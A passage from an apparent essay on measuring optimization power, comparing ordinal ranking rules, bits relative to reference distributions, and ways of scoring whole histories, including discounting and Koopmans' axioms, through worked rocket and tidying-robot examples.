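There are nine equally likely pairs of results for A and B. A wins in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's results. Likewise, B beats C in five pairs out of nine, and C beats A in five out of nine. If winning more often meant being the stronger optimizer, A would be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A.

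Gilbert and Weng call this rule probabilistic dominance and report that researchers use it for learning from pairwise preferences. They classify it under Peter Fishburn's generalization of expected utility, which permits cycles. Fishburn's theory gives rankings with cycles a precise mathematical form, but degrees of optimization are supposed to lie on a single scale, and no scale can contain a cycle.

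Statisticians make the same comparison when they pool two samples, rank all the observations and compare the average ranks. The blog post *Ordinal data* (2025) objects that such tests are not ordinal, since they do arithmetic on ranks. This seems too harsh for a single pair of samples, because renumbering the results in the same order leaves every rank, and so the outcome of the test, unchanged. The objection is stronger with more samples, because a result's rank depends on which other sample it is pooled with. For example, state 5, which C sometimes reaches, ranks above two of A's three states but only one of B's.

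One way to remove the cycle is to score each agent by its average chance of beating all the others. The highest scorer is called the Borda winner, and *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) adopts it as the goal for decision processes without numerical rewards. Agents A, B and C all score 0.5, so they tie. But the scores now depend on who else takes part. Suppose the engineer adds a third design that always returns a few samples, and counts a tie as half a win. Agent 1 scores 0.75 against it and agent 2 scores 0.99. The averages are

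agent 1: (0.505 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.6275

agent 2: (0.495 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.7425

Agent 2 now comes out ahead, although the new design loses to both.

This score also brings back real values. Ranking agents by it is equivalent to ranking them by expected value, where a state's value is the chance that it beats a result drawn at random from the whole field, with ties again counting half.

### Decisions in several steps

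So far each agent has produced a single lottery. The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The rewards are usually numbers, but in 2011 Paul Weng replaced them with grades on an ordered scale. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains that one can use such grades to compare states but not to say how large the difference is.

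An expected sum of rewards has no meaning for such grades, so researchers have tried various substitutes. Weng looks for the policy that maximizes a quantile of the grades received. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps a record of how often each grade occurs and computes the value of a state from this distribution. Gilbert and Weng avoid adding up rewards by ranking only the states in which an episode can end. They developed a learning algorithm for this setting and tested it on a simple model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

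They warn that a policy which maximizes a quantile at the start may contain later steps that no longer maximize it when they are reached. For example, suppose a rocket carrying samples has a 1 in 4 chance of exploding at launch, which leaves no samples. If it survives, the engineer can choose a safe route home, which certainly returns most of the samples (s2), or a fast route, which returns all of them with probability 0.6 and a few with probability 0.4. She compares the routes by their medians.

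| When she compares them | Safe route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | s2: 0.75, s4: 0.25; median s2 | s1: 0.45, s3: 0.30, s4: 0.25; median s3 |
| After a successful launch | s2: 1; median s2 | s1: 0.6, s3: 0.4; median s1 |

Before launch, she plans to take the safe route. After a successful launch, she prefers the fast one, even though her plan already allowed for everything she has learned.

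The example also violates independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses their ranking. Each route's lottery before launch is its lottery after launch mixed with the same 25% chance of an explosion. This mixing multiplies the difference in expected value between the routes by 0.75, which can't change its sign. So no assignment of values to the four states lets expected value reproduce all the median's rankings.

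Counting wins also violates independence. Suppose agent A normally beats agent B by a margin of 1/9, but each now tosses a coin before acting and, on tails, does what C would do. There are four equally likely combinations: A against B, A against C, C against B, and C against C. A's average margin is (1/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 + 0) / 4 = −1/36, so B now beats A.

Gilbert and Weng list three ways decision theorists deal with such changes of mind. A consequentialist does at each step whatever looks best from there, so the engineer would take the fast route. A resolute person makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. The third approach is to look for a plan that is a reasonable compromise between what is best at the start and what is best later.

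The consequentialist approach can produce worse results by the ordering itself. Suppose the engineer foresees before launch that she will switch to the fast route. She can prevent this by locking the controls, but she would lose a few samples by doing so, and a successful flight would then end in a state slightly below s2 but still above s3. The lock gives her a better median than the fast route, so she installs it. She would have done better to leave the controls unlocked and take the safe route anyway. Gilbert and Weng choose the resolute approach for their algorithm.

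They also show how to find the best quantile that any policy can achieve. For each end state, they find the lowest chance, under any policy, of ending there or somewhere worse. The best achievable lower quantile is the lowest-ranked state for which this minimum is at least τ. Before launch, the minimum is 0.25 for s3 or worse, on the safe route, and 0.55 for s2 or worse, on the fast route. With τ = 0.5, the best achievable quantile is therefore s2.

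Once the engineer knows this target, she only needs to minimize the chance of falling short of it. This is the same as maximizing expected reward when s2 or better earns 1 and anything worse earns 0. After a successful launch, the same calculation gives s1 as the target, so the reward that fits her goal changes and she switches routes. If she is resolute, she keeps the original target, so her reward stays fixed. Even a goal that uses only the ordering can therefore lead to reward maximization over time. However, these rewards depend on the level and on what the available policies can achieve, and they don't measure how good the states are.

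### What giving up state values costs

The engineer could avoid choosing a level by calling one agent better only if its quantile is at least as high at every level and higher at some. This is stochastic dominance again, and it leaves agents 1 and 2 unranked. *Ordinal data* recommends accepting such gaps. In its example, a death is worse than a heart attack, but the order doesn't determine whether a death is worse than two heart attacks, or fifty. The post concludes that most comparisons between two samples remain undefined without a model that guarantees dominance.

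She could instead favor whichever agent has the higher quantile at more of the levels. Agent 1 would then win, because it has the higher quantile at 51% of them. But agents A, B and C would form a cycle again, because A has a higher quantile than B at two thirds of the levels, and so does B against C and C against A. A third option is to average the quantiles over all levels. This gives a complete and transitive ranking, but an average needs numbers for the states, and the equal-weight average of all the quantiles is the expected value. The theorem of Fadina and colleagues explains why these methods fail, since it shows that any ranking that meets their conditions has to rely on a single level.

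Relying on a single quantile level discards a lot of information. A quantile assigns each agent one of the available states, so with four states there can be at most four grades of optimizer. A design that returns most of the samples 51% of the time and destroys them otherwise has the same median as one that always returns most of them. Rostek advises against the rule when the spread of outcomes is a concern. For someone comparing the strength of two rockets as optimizers, this loss of information is probably a more serious defect than the change of mind after launch, which mainly troubles people who have to act on the rule. Even an outside observer, though, would rank the two routes differently depending on whether she counts failed launches.

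Unlike expected value, the quantile rule guarantees that two engineers will rank the designs the same way if they agree on the order of the states, the probabilities and the level, even if they disagree about the value of a full load. Rostek recommends quantiles for this reason when a rule has to serve people with different preferences, or when a person doesn't trust her own estimate of how much better one state is than another.

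Bagiński's claim is therefore too strong, since the engineer can rank agents 1 and 2 without assigning real values to states. But the ordering and the probabilities don't determine the ranking by themselves. She must also choose a rule and, if it compares quantiles, a quantile level, and either choice can change which agent ranks higher. By doing without state values, she also gives up the independence axiom, and with it the guarantee that a plan she ranks highest today will still rank highest when she has to carry it out.

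## Where do the numbers come from when an ordering is turned into values?

Averaging over a lottery requires a number for each state, and an ordering doesn't supply any. To produce them, Bagiński considers either numbering the ranks or converting each rank into bits with Altair's absolute optimization. Both methods add something to the ordering, and in the rocket example this addition determines which agent scores higher.

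### Numbering the ranks

Numbering the four ranks of the rocket example 3, 2, 1 and 0 gave agent 1 an average of 2 and agent 2 an average of 1.98. Suppose the engineer now adds a fifth entry to her mission log, "about half of the samples", between "most" (s2) and "a few" (s3). Neither rocket ever returns half of the samples, but s1 now has the number 4 and s2 has the number 3:

agent 1: 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 1 = 2.50

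agent 2: 0.99 · 3 + 0.01 · 0 = 2.97

Agent 2 now scores higher, although the rockets behave as before and the original four states are still in the same order. If the engineer had put the extra entry between "all" and "most", agent 1 would have scored 2.50 and agent 2 would have stayed at 1.98. The distance between two states depends on how many other states she lists between them, and she may have chosen that level of detail for reasons unrelated to value.

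Some orderings have no ranks to number. For example, between any two heights a probe in a crater can have, there is always another. One would first have to divide the heights into bands, and the width of the bands would then determine the values.

Bagiński compares rank numbering to treating all possibilities as equally likely when one has no idea how likely they are. If there are no ties, a state's number is the count of states below it, so dividing that number by the length of the log gives the chance that the state ranks above one drawn from the log at random. For s2 in the original log, this is 2/4. Rank numbering therefore already relies on a probability distribution in which every log entry is equally likely. Altair's method makes the distribution explicit and lets one choose another.

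### Bits and the reference distribution

A state's absolute optimization is minus the base-2 logarithm of its tail mass, the reference probability of reaching a state at least as good. If the four states are equally likely, s1 scores 2 bits, s2 scores 1, s3 scores 0.415 and s4 scores 0. Agent 1 averages 1.21 bits and agent 2 averages 0.99.

Suppose that the engineer instead uses the record of an older rocket as her reference distribution.

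| State | Frequency with the old rocket | Tail mass | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (all samples) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| s2 (most) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 2.25 |
| s3 (a few) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| s4 (none) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

Agent 1 now averages 1.53 bits and agent 2 averages 2.23. The step from s3 up to s2 is worth 1.51 bits because the old rocket often got no further than s3. The step from s2 to s1 is worth only 0.07 bits because, when the old rocket did get past s3, it nearly always brought everything home. Agent 2 scores higher because it reliably takes the step at which the old rocket often failed. An engineer whose old rocket had failed in other ways could have ranked the agents the other way. For any spacing of the states, some reference distribution will produce it.

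Bagiński calls the default agent a "measuring stick" of optimization. Yet switching the default agent can change which of two amounts of optimization is greater, whereas switching from feet to metres never changes which of two planks is longer.

Bits have one clear advantage over rank numbers. If the reference distribution describes a real process, adding an entry for half of the samples to the log doesn't change the bits, because the old rocket never returned half and so all the tail masses stay the same. In a footnote to *Introduction to optimization*, Altair makes a similar point about continuous orderings, that stretching or squeezing the axis of states doesn't change the bits because only the probability mass matters.

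Counting states, as Yudkowsky first proposed, loses this advantage. A commenter on his earlier post *Optimization* gave the example of searching for the shortest vector. The answer is always the zero vector, but allowing larger entries or more dimensions raises the score for finding it.

### Which reference?

For the rocket, Altair mentions several possible references. With no knowledge of the outcome, one can treat every position in the volume of space around the two planets as equally likely. If one knows how much energy the fuel will release, one can spread the probability evenly over the outcomes that release that much, or only over the orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site. The more one assumes, the less surprising a safe return becomes and the fewer bits it counts for. He accepts that there is not always an objective choice, and that the choice depends on what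 one wants to measure against. For the crater, he compares the actual ground with other landscapes on which the probes could have landed, since anyone who knows about the slope would expect them to roll down it.

Yudkowsky describes the reference as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization". Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, found that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting this phrase. It could mean that the matter making up the optimizer is gone, that it is present but inactive, or that the optimizer never existed. He found the absence of optimization easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

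A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that acts on the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, this means treating all 2^1,000,000,000 signals it could send each second as equally likely. The commenter liked that this separates skill from physical power. A paralysed person would not count as a weaker optimizer for being unable to raise an arm, because random nerve signals wouldn't raise it either.

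Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random inputs to its controls swerves about and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays where it is. The commenter replied that driving with zero intelligence means blindly fiddling with the controls. Suppose the ordering ranks undamaged cars above damaged ones, and the driver leaves the car parked. Random control and a car that stands still anyway are both valid baselines, for different questions. Leaving the car parked may score many bits against the first, but it scores none against the second.

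### Why the logarithm?

In 2008 Yudkowsky took logarithms because the probabilities were inconveniently small. A better reason is that logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose a process optimizes two independent systems, and the reference would do at least as well with probability 1/4 in one and 1/8 in the other. It would do at least as well in both with probability 1/32, so the combined score is 5 bits, the sum of the separate scores of 2 and 3 bits. Apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm is the only function that adds up in this way and gives higher scores to less likely results.

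This additivity can fail when a single ordering ranks the combined result. With three coin flips ranked by the number of heads, two heads and a tail score 1 bit in total, although each head on its own is worth 1 bit. The total is lower than the sum because the other ways of getting two heads count as equally good overall, even though each does worse on one of the coins. If the overall ordering respects the orderings of the parts, the sum of the separate scores is an upper limit on the combined score.

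Even where the scores do add up, the total may not measure an optimizer's strength. One LessWrong commenter imagined a machine that always brings a puzzle with eight equally likely states to its single best state. The machine scores 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 bits for two, but it seems odd to say that being given a second puzzle made it stronger. The commenter proposed calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and measuring power by the expected number of bits on one occasion. Bagiński uses the same kind of average to compare his two agents.

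The argument from additivity doesn't support that average, however, because it concerns systems that run side by side, whereas only one of the alternatives in a lottery will happen. Other functions of the tail mass preserve the ordering just as well. For instance, one could score each state by the total reference probability of all lower-ranked states, which is 1 minus the tail mass.

| Reference distribution | Average bits, agent 1 | Average bits, agent 2 | Average share beaten, agent 1 | Average share beaten, agent 2 |
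|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely states | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Five equally likely states | 1.32 | 1.31 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Old rocket | 1.53 | 2.23 | 0.600 | 0.782 |

In the middle row, which includes the entry for half of the samples, agent 1 scores slightly higher in bits and agent 2 scores clearly higher in shares. Both scores use the same ordering and reference distribution. Agent 1 comes out ahead in bits because the last step, from s2 to s1, is worth a full bit, whereas every step adds the same amount to the share.

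One could also score a state by the average number of independent tries the reference process would need to do at least as well, which is 1 divided by the tail mass. Suppose one agent always achieves a 10-bit result, while another achieves a 40-bit result once in 100 attempts and otherwise ends in the worst state. The reliable agent has the higher average in bits, 10 against 0.4, but the erratic one has the higher average in tries, about 11 billion against 1,024. Choosing the function therefore has the same effect as choosing an attitude to risk, which is what the two engineers disagreed about when they chose between the safe and the risky rocket.

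### What a bit means

Despite all this, a score in bits has a definite meaning once someone has chosen the reference. Suppose the ordering is continuous, so that the reference process has no chance of landing on any particular rank. The tail mass of its result is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A result scores b bits or more exactly when its tail mass is at most 2^(−b), so the reference process achieves this with probability 2^(−b). This holds for craters, rockets and chess games alike. The reference process scores at least 1 bit half of the time, and its average score is

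∫ 2^(−b) db = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits,

with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

When the states come in discrete steps or tie, the average is lower: about 0.85 bits for four equally likely states, 1.09 for eight, and 0 if all states tie. An average of one bit can therefore be above or below this baseline, depending on how finely the ordering divides the states.

A score in bits also corresponds to a number of attempts. If the reference process gets N independent tries at a continuous ordering and keeps the best, its average score is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / ln 2. For a thousand tries this is about 10.8 bits, so an agent that averages 10.8 bits does as well, on this scale, as the best of a thousand tries by the reference process. For large N, each doubling adds about one bit.

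Equal scores in different domains don't imply equal difficulty, as the earlier comparison between one hill and many hills suggests. Shane Legg raised this objection in the discussion of *Optimization*, and Yudkowsky answered that one can build some of the difficulty into the measure on states. For example, a person who has lost her keys looks first in the likely or convenient places, as if those were more probable. A solution that people call obvious has a high probability under such a measure, so finding it earns few bits.

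*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that people judge solutions from a base level of intelligence instead of comparing them with random noise. It gives this as one reason why many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI, since the machines did worse than solutions a human would find obvious. But if the reference describes a searcher, the score depends on which searcher is chosen, because a target that is hard for a snail may be obvious to a chimpanzee. Legg wasn't satisfied, because the simple count of bits still ignores how hard the target was to find.

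Bits don't measure how good a result is either. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair compares two optimizers that reach outcomes of equal utility, with the same share of reference outcomes above them. The first missed outcomes that were only slightly better, while the second missed outcomes that were vastly better. The second seems less impressive, but both get the same number of bits. The engineer who averages bits over her flights is averaging how rarely the old rocket did as well, which is useful to know but may not match how much she wants the samples.

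Treating bits as evidence of an optimizer is also a problem. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the tail mass to the p-value in statistics, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing unusual is going on. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 trials. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, we have to compare the probability of the actual result with an optimizer to its probability without one. The score can still describe the result, but a high score alone doesn't prove that anything was optimizing.

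### States that the reference never reaches

If the reference gives zero probability to a state and everything above it, the tail mass is 0 and the score is infinite. This happens with one of the most natural baselines, which is what would happen without any rocket. The samples would stay on the foreign planet, so s4 has probability 1 and the other states have probability 0. Agents 1 and 2 then both have an infinite average, and so does a rocket that returns a few samples once in a billion flights.

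Altair defends the infinite score in a comment on *Introduction to optimization*. He argues that randomly drawing exactly the number at the end of a continuous range would be infinitely surprising, so an infinite number of bits matches intuition. That may be reasonable for a single outcome, but if one averages over outcomes, any nonzero chance of an infinite score makes the average infinite.

The usual remedy is to never assign a probability of exactly 0. The engineer might allow a one-in-a-million chance each that all, most or a few of the samples somehow reach Earth without a rocket. Agent 1 then averages 19.1 bits and agent 2 averages 18.7. But perhaps another mission is more likely to pick up a few samples than most or all of them. If she raises only the probability of "a few", to one in a thousand, agent 1 drops to 14.9 bits while agent 2 stays at 18.7. The ranking of her rockets now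 depends on the relative sizes of tiny probabilities that she has no good way to estimate.

### Is the reference in the world or in the observer's mind?

Probabilities often describe what someone knows, so some people doubt that a measure based on them can describe the world. The LessWrong post *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* considers the idea that optimizing means pushing the world into improbable states. Many people would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer, but a good enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX. Likewise, an asteroid's impact can be predicted years ahead. The post asks whether optimization is a feature of the world or an artifact of someone's model of it.

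Commenters replied that the low probability is the probability in a world without the optimizer. The predictor foresees the companies' success because it foresees what Musk will do, but it can still work out what would have happened if he had never existed.

In a separate discussion, another commenter gave the example of a robot he has built to tidy rooms. He believes that without the robot, the room would be tidy with a probability of only 1/2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. Learning more about how the robot works doesn't reduce this score, because the probability is for the room without the robot. If he becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, the score goes up. Even a perfectly informed observer could therefore see optimization, contrary to the worry that they never would. In a deterministic world, such an observer would give the robot infinitely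 many bits if the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, and no bits if it would have become tidy anyway.

A critic in the same discussion was more worried about how anyone would find the right reference distribution. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but if the reference distribution gives the taco the same probability in both places, getting one counts for the same number of bits. Making tacos less likely in the desert would fix this, but someone has to decide how much less likely. The critic argued that constructing the correct reference distribution is the entire problem, because it requires knowing in advance how hard things are, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

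The robot's builder suggested a controlled experiment, recording what happens to a messy room when the robot works in it, then setting up the same room again and recording what happens without the robot. The reference then comes from observation, and two people who disagree about a frequency can settle it by running more trials.

It still leaves the builder some choices. If he restores exactly the same conditions in a deterministic world, the room without the robot ends up the same way every time. To get probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, he has to let something vary, such as whether a flatmate comes home, and decide what may vary and how often. He also needs many trials. Estimating a probability of 1/2,048 usually takes thousands of runs, and confirming a 40-bit score directly would take on the order of a trillion. For high scores, he would need a model of the room, so his assumptions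 about the room would matter again.

A defender of the ordinal definition replied to the critics that the definition of optimization is separate from its measure. On this view, bits measure how much a system optimizes, just as length measures an object but doesn't make it an object. This reply protects the definition, because whether a state has risen in the ordering doesn't depend on a reference distribution. But comparing agents 1 and 2 means asking how much each one optimizes, and that still requires a reference distribution.

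Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, raises a further problem with the baseline in *Meaning & Agency* (2023). He starts from Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he believes that his friend is trying to get there. One might measure how well the friend optimizes by comparing the trip with random turns at every intersection. This baseline differs from what Yudkowsky expects, so to obtain it he has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping the rest of his beliefs.

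Leaving the agent out may be easy in this case, but Demski doubts that one can do it in general without a way to recognise agents, because one must first identify where the agent begins and ends. He therefore regards the measure as a check to apply after finding an agent, not as a method for finding one.

The engineer can accept this because she knows which part of the system is the rocket and can replace it with an older one. A container of mixing gases also counts as optimizing under the ordinal definition, but it has no such part to replace. To measure the gas in bits, one would have to choose a reference distribution without a default agent, as Altair does for the crater when he imagines other landscapes.

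## How should a whole history be scored?

So far, we have scored each rocket only by the state in which its flight ended. Many systems have no natural end. To compare two of them, we must turn long sequences of ranked states into a single verdict, which is hard even when chance plays no role.

Suppose the builder of the tidying robot wants to compare two new models. He distinguishes eight states of the room, all equally likely at every hour under his reference distribution, so the tidiest state scores 3 bits, the second-best 2, the fourth-best 1 and the messiest 0. Robot X has the room in the tidiest state after one hour but then lets it slip to the fourth-best, where it stays. Robot Y spends the first hour emptying the cupboards onto the floor, then keeps the room in the second-best state from the second hour on.

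| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Every later hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History X (bits) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History Y (bits) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A history is the sequence of states a system passes through. The ordering puts X ahead in the first hour and Y ahead in every later hour, but it doesn't rank the two histories as wholes.

### Scoring by rank alone

One can fix a horizon and compare the states at that moment. Y then ranks higher unless the builder stops after one hour. Bagiński regards the horizon as a free parameter because a room, unlike a game of chess, has no natural end.

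The builder could instead wait until each room stops changing, but he then has to decide how many unchanged hours are enough, which is another free parameter. One system in Altair's *The optimization toolbox* looks unimpressive until it suddenly rises in the ordering, and a convergence test could easily end the measurement just before that rise.

A third rule requires each state to be at least as good as the one before. Y passes and X fails. But a robot that never moves also passes, while Y would have failed if it had emptied the cupboards in the second hour instead of the first. Bagiński rejects the rule because it excludes agents that let the state get worse for a while and later more than make up for it. He also considers dividing a history into episodes and requiring only that the episodes improve. This requires deciding where each episode ends and how to score the states within it, so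 the original problem recurs within each episode.

The remaining rules that work for any numbering of the ranks score a history by a quantile of its states. X has the better peak and minimum, but over 100 hours Y has the higher quantile at every level above 1% and up to 99%. Bagiński notes that high levels favour an agent that tries to hit the peak once, while low levels favour one that keeps the state from deteriorating. A quantile also ignores when each state occurred, so a room that is perfectly tidy only when the guests arrive scores the same as one that was perfectly tidy only the week before.

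### Adding up values

Bagiński's last option is to give each state a value and add the values up, either to a horizon or with a discount factor γ. With bits as values, the discounted sums are

X: 3 + γ + γ² + … = 3 + γ / (1 − γ)

Y: 0 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ / (1 − γ)

X wins if γ / (1 − γ) is less than 3, which is true when γ is below 3/4. Without discounting, X has a total of n + 2 bits after n hours and Y has 2n − 2. They are tied after four hours, and Y leads from the fifth hour on.

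Raising the value of the tidiest state from 3 to 6, with the other values fixed, leaves the ordering unchanged. But X now wins for every γ below 6/7, and Y needs eight hours to take the lead in the undiscounted sum. A reference distribution would produce exactly these values if it made the room perfectly tidy one time in 64 instead of one in eight, and made the second-best state correspondingly more likely. With a discount factor of 0.8, this change alone makes X win instead of Y.

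Discounting treats time much like chance. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ makes the hours' weights add up to 1. The result is the expected value of the state in the last hour observed, if observation ends after each hour with probability 1 − γ. History X then corresponds to a lottery that gives the tidiest state with probability 1 − γ and the fourth-best with probability γ. History Y gives the messiest state with probability 1 − γ and the second-best with probability γ. If γ is at most 1/2, the first lottery stochastically dominates the second, so X scores higher under any values that fit the ordering. If γ is above 1/2, X scores higher under some of these values and Y under others.

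A discount factor sometimes describes a fact. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down in any hour, and the builder doesn't care about the room afterwards, γ should be 0.99. But a room still exists after its robot breaks down, and the ordering ranks its later states too. The factor then expresses only how much the observer cares about later hours.

Small differences in the factor can also matter a lot. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. The factor also depends on the length of a step. If the builder looks into the room every half hour, the threshold of 3/4 becomes its square root, about 0.87. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* treats time as an ordering, which captures only which of two moments comes first. Discounting also depends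 on how far apart the moments are, so it adds distances to the ordering of time, just as state values add distances to the ordering of states.

Bagiński also allows hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These weights have no finite sum, so an endless history would still need a horizon. The ranking can also depend on when counting starts. Two bits in the first hour score 2, while three bits in the second score 1.5. If both results come ten hours later, they score 2/11 and 3/12, or about 0.18 and 0.25, so their order reverses. A constant discount factor prevents such reversals because a delay shrinks both scores in the same proportion.

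### What does a sum of bits mean?

Suppose the flat is empty for ten hours, so the room stays in whatever state it reached in the first hour, with or without a robot. If this is the tidiest state, it scores 3 bits each hour, or 30 bits in total. The reference process does this well one time in eight, because the first hour determines the rest, but a score of 30 bits should mean that it does so only about once in a billion attempts.

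The total would be right if someone rearranged the room at random every hour. The reference process would then have to reach the tidiest state ten times in a row, which has a probability of (1/8)¹⁰, or 2⁻³⁰. But a sum of bits can mislead even with a fresh start at every step. When the ordering is continuous, the reference process averages 1.44 bits per step, or about 14.4 bits over ten steps, while a robot that scores exactly 1 bit each time totals only 10.

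Bagiński computes a separate reference distribution for each step, by pairing the environment with a reference agent. This reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. Suppose that without a robot, a flatmate has a 1 in 8 chance each hour of tidying the room perfectly, after which it stays tidy. The score of the tidiest state falls from 3 bits after one hour to 0.44 bits after ten, since by then the room would probably be tidy anyway. If the room is perfectly tidy from the first hour onward, its hourly scores add up to 12.1 bits over ten hours. But the flatmate alone produces this history with probability 1 in 8, which corresponds to only 3 bits.

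Such a sum treats bits as a kind of reward, so the total is a return. We can still rank robots by it, but it no longer measures how unlikely a result was.

### Do later states make earlier ones irrelevant?

In a comment that Bagiński reproduces in a footnote, Altair says he never aggregates over a trajectory, because the goodness of the later states completely screens off the goodness of the earlier ones. Once we know the samples are safely on Earth, whether the rocket took a detour doesn't affect the ordering.

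This reply fits the definition of optimization as movement. Suppose both robots start with the room in its fourth-best state, which scores 1 bit, and we add up the gains in each hour instead of the levels. X gains 2 bits and then loses 2, for a total of 0. Y loses 1 bit and then gains 2, for a total of 1. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total gain always equals the last state's score minus the first's. They also cancel when we average Altair's optimization power, which is bits per unit of time, over the whole interval.

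Discounting the gains prevents this cancellation. X then scores 2 − 2γ and Y scores −1 + 2γ, so X scores higher if γ is below 3/4, as before. Discounted gains and discounted levels always give the same ranking for histories with the same starting state. So if an observer discounts, the path affects the score even when she counts only gains.

The reply seems less convincing when the earlier hours matter in their own right, for example to someone who has to live in the room. Altair answers that if an agent values remembering that something happened, the memory is part of the agent's state, and therefore part of the total state that the ordering ranks. But Bagiński ranks only states of the environment, to prevent an agent from improving its score by altering itself. Altair concedes that this removes the agent's memories from the ordering.

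One could store the record elsewhere, such as in a logbook on the wall. Pitis gives a general construction for a related problem, in which preferences about the future depend on the past. Two histories count as the same internal state only if they end in the same outer state and lead to the same ranking of all future plans. The present state then contains everything about the past that bears on later choices, but even a finite environment can produce uncountably many internal states. If the builder also records everything else he cares about in the past, his ordering of states amounts to an ordering of histories.

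### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

In the form that Bagiński uses, Altair's counterfactual optimization is

Ω_cf = Ω(state at time t) − Ω(starting state) − (average gain over the same time)

The last term is an average over many starting states. If two agents start from the same state and are scored with the same average, the last two terms are the same for both and don't affect their ranking. Ranking them by expected counterfactual optimization is therefore the same as choosing a time t and ranking them by the expected number of bits at that time. For the robots, Y scores higher at every t from the second hour on.

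This equivalence depends on what goes into the average. Altair suggests averaging over all possible starting states, or perhaps a sample of them. If the builder computes a separate average for each robot by running it from many starting states, a robot that improves every room by 2 bits scores zero in all of them, because the average already includes its improvement. To compare robots, he needs an average that doesn't depend on which one he is testing, as Bagiński assumes.

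The subtraction can still be useful for judging a single system. Altair says his measures allow a more precise discussion of bottle caps. A cap keeps water in a bottle, so the state doesn't rise and the relative optimization is zero. If many of the starting states in the average have no cap, and the water spills, the average gain is negative, and subtracting it gives the cap a positive score. A reader of the draft doubted that this was the relevant difference, and thought a bottle cap fails to be an optimizer because it no longer keeps the water in when its surroundings change.

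Both of Altair's ideas have trouble with systems that never settle. Suppose robot Z tidies the room perfectly in every odd hour and a flatmate wrecks it in every even hour, while robot W keeps the room in the fourth-best state throughout. Z's room keeps changing, so it has no last state to screen off the rest. Counterfactual optimization puts Z ahead by 2 bits if t is odd and W ahead by 1 bit if t is even. Over a long time Z averages 1.5 bits and W averages 1 bit, but Z's lead depends on the values assigned to the states. If the three tidiest states were worth 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2 instead, the states would keep the same order, but Z's average would fall to 0.75, below W's.

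Other systems never settle but still allow a clear comparison. Altair's example in *The optimization toolbox* is a glider gun in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The gun keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders. He ranks states by how many gliders they contain and proposes a span of 1,000 generations. If one gun is faster than another and both have enough empty space, the faster gun will eventually get ahead and stay ahead, so the exact span hardly matters.

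This suggests ranking one history above another if its state is better at every step from some point on, which requires neither a horizon nor values. By this rule, Y ranks above X, and Z and W remain unranked. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar rule to compare policies, but it compares the whole histories up to each step, not just the states at that step.

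### Koopmans and the case for discounting

The best-known justification of discounting comes from economics. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered programs that specify what people consume in each period of an endless future. He showed that simple postulates about the utility of such programs imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. Gonçalo Fonseca, in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, likens the method to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that Koopmans starts from a ranking of whole programs instead of lotteries and derives a number for each period.

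Koopmans's original treatment had technical gaps. For instance, his postulates unintentionally imply that utility is bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired them. Applied to histories instead of consumption, their main conditions are:

- Sensitivity: changing the first state alone can make a history better or worse.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: if two histories differ only in their first two states, their ranking doesn't depend on what follows.
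- Stationarity: if two histories begin with the same state, removing it and moving everything else forward by one step doesn't change their ranking.
- Tail robustness: if a history is better than staying in some state forever, it remains better when one replaces everything after a sufficiently late step with that state. The same holds for "worse".

They also require that the ranking be complete, transitive and continuous in a certain sense, and that every history be exactly as good as some constant history. A ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it orders histories by a discounted sum of continuous state values, with a discount factor between 0 and 1. The ranking determines the discount factor uniquely and the state values up to the choice of zero point and unit.

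Stationarity makes each step's weight a fixed multiple of the previous step's weight. This factor must be below 1, because otherwise a tiny improvement that lasts forever would outweigh any loss in the first step. Fonseca makes the ethical point that without discounting, one could justify ruining one generation for minuscule gains that go on forever. With discounting, every generation still counts, but later ones count less.

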